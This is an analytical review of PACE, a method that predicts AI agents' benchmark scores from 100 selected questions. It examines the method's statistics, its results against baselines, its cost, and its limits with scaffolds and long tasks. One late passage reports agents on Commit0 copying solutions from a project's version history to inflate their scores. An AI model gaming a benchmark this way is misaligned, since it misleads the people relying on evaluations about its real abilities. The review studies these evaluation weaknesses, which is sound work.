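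The PACE study used 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and predicted their scores on GAIA and three coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-bench. Problem reports in SWE-bench Multimodal include images such as screenshots, and in SWT-bench the agent writes tests that reproduce reported bugs. The agent scores came from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs every model in the OpenHands scaffold. The 44,238 candidate questions came from 19 benchmarks of skills such as planning, coding, following instructions and interpreting images.

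### Two ways of choosing questions

The first measure of a question is its relevance to the target benchmark, defined as the absolute value of Spearman's rho between the models' results on the question and their agent scores. An invented example has four models and three questions.

| Model | Agent score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | pass | fail | pass |
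| B | 65% | pass | fail | fail |
| C | 60% | fail | pass | fail |
| D | 50% | fail | pass | pass |
| Relevance | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |

Only the weaker agents pass question 2, but it is as relevant as question 1 because the regression can give it a negative weight. Question 3 does not help rank the agents.

The other measure, leverage, does not depend on the target benchmark. Song and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which finds a few underlying patterns in the table of models and questions. The leverage of question *i* is

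*h*ᵢ = Σ *V*²,

where each *V* is how strongly the question contributes to one of the patterns. A question with high leverage reflects the main ways in which the models differ.

PACE selects 100 questions, some with the highest relevance and the rest with the highest product of relevance and leverage. It uses ridge regression to make a prediction from each group, then takes a weighted average of the two predictions. To decide which of two models is better, it fits another regression to the differences between their answers.

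Song and colleagues don't make clear which of a new model's answers PACE uses. To use the leverage group, PACE calculates where the model falls on the underlying patterns. They describe this calculation as using the model's answers to all the candidate questions, but they also state that a new model answers only the 100 chosen ones. If the reported results used all the answers, they overstate how well 100 questions can predict agent scores.

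### Testing on models left out

With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by chance. Suppose 13 models answered every question by coin toss. Each question would have 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely patterns of passes and failures, and 24 of them would divide the models perfectly into a stronger and a weaker group. About 130 of the 44,238 questions would show one of these 24 patterns, enough to fill all 100 places with questions that predict nothing.

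To guard against this, Song and colleagues used only the other 13 models to choose the questions and fit the regression each time they left one out.

PACE tunes the method's settings on held-out models but does not say whether those models came only from the 13 calibration models in each round. These settings include the weights of the two predictions, the number of questions in each group and the penalty in the regression. If the tuning used the same predictions as the final test, the reported errors are too low.

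The strength of the penalty may greatly affect the predictions. Song and colleagues fitted the regression to 300 copies of each agent score, each recalculated from a random resample of the benchmark's tasks. This lowered the average error from 4.57 to 3.80 points and raised the rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified from 0.39 to 0.67. They attribute the gain to the regression no longer treating noisy scores as exact. However, the copies average out to almost the original score, so in a ridge regression they mainly multiply the squared errors by 300 while the penalty stays the same, which is nearly equivalent to using a much lighter penalty.

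### Results and simple alternatives

The table compares PACE with an ordinary ridge regression that keeps the 100 questions with the largest weights. Song and colleagues set this baseline's penalty to the value that worked best on the held-out models.

| Target | Error, PACE | Error, ridge | Rho, PACE | Rho, ridge | Pairs in right order, PACE | Pairs in right order, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
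| GAIA | 5.77 | 7.10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 83% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 2.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 79% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 2.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85% | 82% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 8.03 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 90% | 83% |
| Average | 3.80 | 5.16 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 84% | 81% |

Song and colleagues summarise the results as an error under 4 points and a rank correlation above 0.80. Both figures are averages over the four benchmarks, and the results on GAIA alone meet neither threshold.

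The paper does not report the error from guessing that a new model will get the average score of the other models, but its Lasso baseline probably shows it. Lasso is a regression that can set weights to exactly zero. With its heaviest penalty, it had an average error of 7.49 points and a rank correlation of 0.00, as one would expect if every weight was zero and it predicted only the average score. PACE therefore roughly halves the error of a guess that requires no testing of the new model.

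The improvement looks smaller on SWE-bench Verified. PACE's error is lowest there, but mainly because the models have similar scores. Lasso's error was 2.82 points with the best of five penalties. The heaviest penalty makes Lasso guess the average score, so guessing the average must have an error of at least 2.82 points. The ordinary correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.61, so the predictions account for at most 37% of the variation.

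An error of 2 points is also large compared with the gaps between the leading models. OpenHands (2026) noted only a small gap on this benchmark between Claude Opus 4.5 and several others, including Gemini 3 Flash. In February 2026 the software developer Simon Willison published a chart of scores from a simpler scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% and Gemini 3 Flash at 75.8%.

#### Could published scores do as well?

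Song and colleagues also did not compare PACE with a prediction from one strong general benchmark or from a few overall scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested prediction from a few overall scores on 84 models and 133 benchmarks, including agent benchmarks. Their method, BenchPress, uses only published total scores. It fits an average level for each model and each benchmark, then adds a correction based on two underlying factors. The first is general ability, and the second separates kinds of work, such as coding and competition mathematics.

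When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. It ranked 83.8% of model pairs correctly, about the same as PACE, and 92.1% of pairs whose scores were at least 5 points apart. The models in their data range from very small ones to GPT-5.5, which makes pairs easier to rank, so these figures don't show that BenchPress is as good as PACE on the same models. They are still good reason for a developer to try published scores before paying for question-by-question data.

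Other studies disagree about how well short tests predict agent performance. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between agent benchmarks and five general ones, including MMLU. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found consistently weak correlations across ten models between agent tasks and single-turn tests of long-document reading. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found a correlation of 0.95 between a simple test of adaptability and SWE-bench, though the resulting predictions had large error bars.

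PACE could succeed where whole benchmarks fail because it selects individual questions for each target. A single measure of ability can't reproduce rankings that differ between benchmarks, as they do on the OpenHands Index. Michelini and Neubig report in *The OpenHands Index* that Claude models lead by a wide margin in software testing, while a GPT model comes first in gathering information.

### What the chosen questions test

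The questions PACE chose do not always resemble the tasks in the benchmark whose scores they predict. SWE-bench Verified consists of text-only coding tasks, but 34 of the 100 questions chosen for it came from VisualWebBench, a test of understanding web pages from images, and 29 came from VisualPuzzles. The set for SWT-bench has 56 questions from PlanBench, a test of planning, and 34 from VisualWebBench. The set for GAIA draws most on PlanBench (37 questions) and IFEval (26), which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. The set for SWE-bench Multimodal is more mixed, with 22 questions from PlanBench and 20 from RepoBench, which tests finding relevant code in a large project.

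Song and colleagues say the SWE-bench Verified set has few coding questions because most of the 14 models already answer them correctly, so those questions barely separate the models. But that does not explain why image questions should predict text-only coding. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, were released for text only, so the image questions may partly identify which models accept images. That could match how these 14 models rank on coding without measuring a skill that coding requires.

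The choices are therefore weak evidence about which skills agents need. Song and colleagues assigned skill labels to whole benchmarks rather than to individual questions, and they caution that the regression's weights may be unreliable for single questions.

### The cost of a prediction

Song and colleagues say PACE costs much less than 1% of a full agent evaluation. Their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this for SWT-bench, where the 100 questions cost about $0.80, or 0.2% of the $421 for the 430 agent tasks. The share is higher for GAIA, where just 83 of the chosen questions cost $0.71, already 1.1% of the roughly $63 for all 165 tasks.

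Even so, few subsets of agent tasks could compete with PACE on price. By the formula for random subsets, it would take about 190 tasks, costing $226, to get an error of 2.09 points for an agent that passes 70% of SWE-bench Verified. PACE also needs no virtual machines for the agent. Using fewer questions makes it only slightly less accurate. Its average error is 4.02 points with 25 questions and 3.44 with 500.

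Adding a new model to the calibration group costs far more. At the same prices, answering every question in the 19 benchmarks would cost about $890, and running the four agent benchmarks would cost another $1,270. A developer has to pay for both unless someone has published the results.

Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to rank candidate models before a full evaluation and to follow a model's progress during training. The evidence supports the first use better, because successive versions of a model in training may differ by less than PACE's average error of 3.8 points, and all 14 test models were released products. PACE's errors might be similar across versions of one model and so cancel when the versions are compared, but they did not test this.

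### What single answers leave out

#### The scaffold

PACE's questions test the model without its scaffold, so a model gets the same predicted score whichever scaffold a developer plans to use. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex, so any single prediction for nano would be wrong by at least 7 points in one of the two scaffolds. The ranking of the smaller models also changed, with GPT-5.4 mini ahead of nano in Terminus-2 and behind it in Codex.

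Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one scaffold. A model's general strength may still roughly predict rankings in other scaffolds, since Bulut found that the model accounted for far more of the variation between agents than the scaffold did. But a team that keeps the same model can't use PACE to find out whether a new scaffold is better.

#### Failures over many steps

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If models can't recover from mistakes, one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of 50-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36%. On 100 single questions as hard as those steps, the two models would differ by one correct answer on average.

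Real agents show this effect. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on one-turn tasks and 51.2 on seven-turn tasks. PACE learns from agent scores that include long tasks, so it can account for such a decline if all models decline at similar rates, but it handles differing rates less well. On *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversations with a simulated user, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn, but GPT-6 Astra had solved the most by the eighth. The four leading agents finished within 6 points of each other, so this is mainly a problem for close comparisons.

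Some behaviour appears only when a model has an environment to act in, so single-inference questions cannot reveal it. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes agents that copied solutions from a project's version history on Commit0, the only benchmark in the index that PACE does not predict. After the team removed the history, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and GPT-5.2 Codex's fell from 62.5% to 50%.

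#### Specially trained and newer models

A developer who knows the 100 questions could train a model on them and raise its predicted score without making it a better agent. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private or replacing them regularly. The predicted score can also be too low if training on long agent tasks improves a model's actual agent score but hardly changes its answers to short questions.

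PACE should work best for models that resemble those in its calibration group. Eleven of the 14 models shared a developer with at least one other model in the group, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's tests of BenchPress, removing all other models from the same developer had no statistically significant effect on errors by their standard. Removing models with very similar scores, regardless of developer, made predictions significantly worse.

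They also tested BenchPress on 27 models using only data from older ones. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores for the new model and 9.20 with only one. Song and colleagues did not run such a test. By June 2026, a snapshot of the OpenHands Index on Hugging Face listed Claude Opus 4.8 with an average score of 71.9%, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring of the 14 calibration models. Because the index already has agent scores for several newer models, testing PACE on them would require only their answers to the chosen questions.
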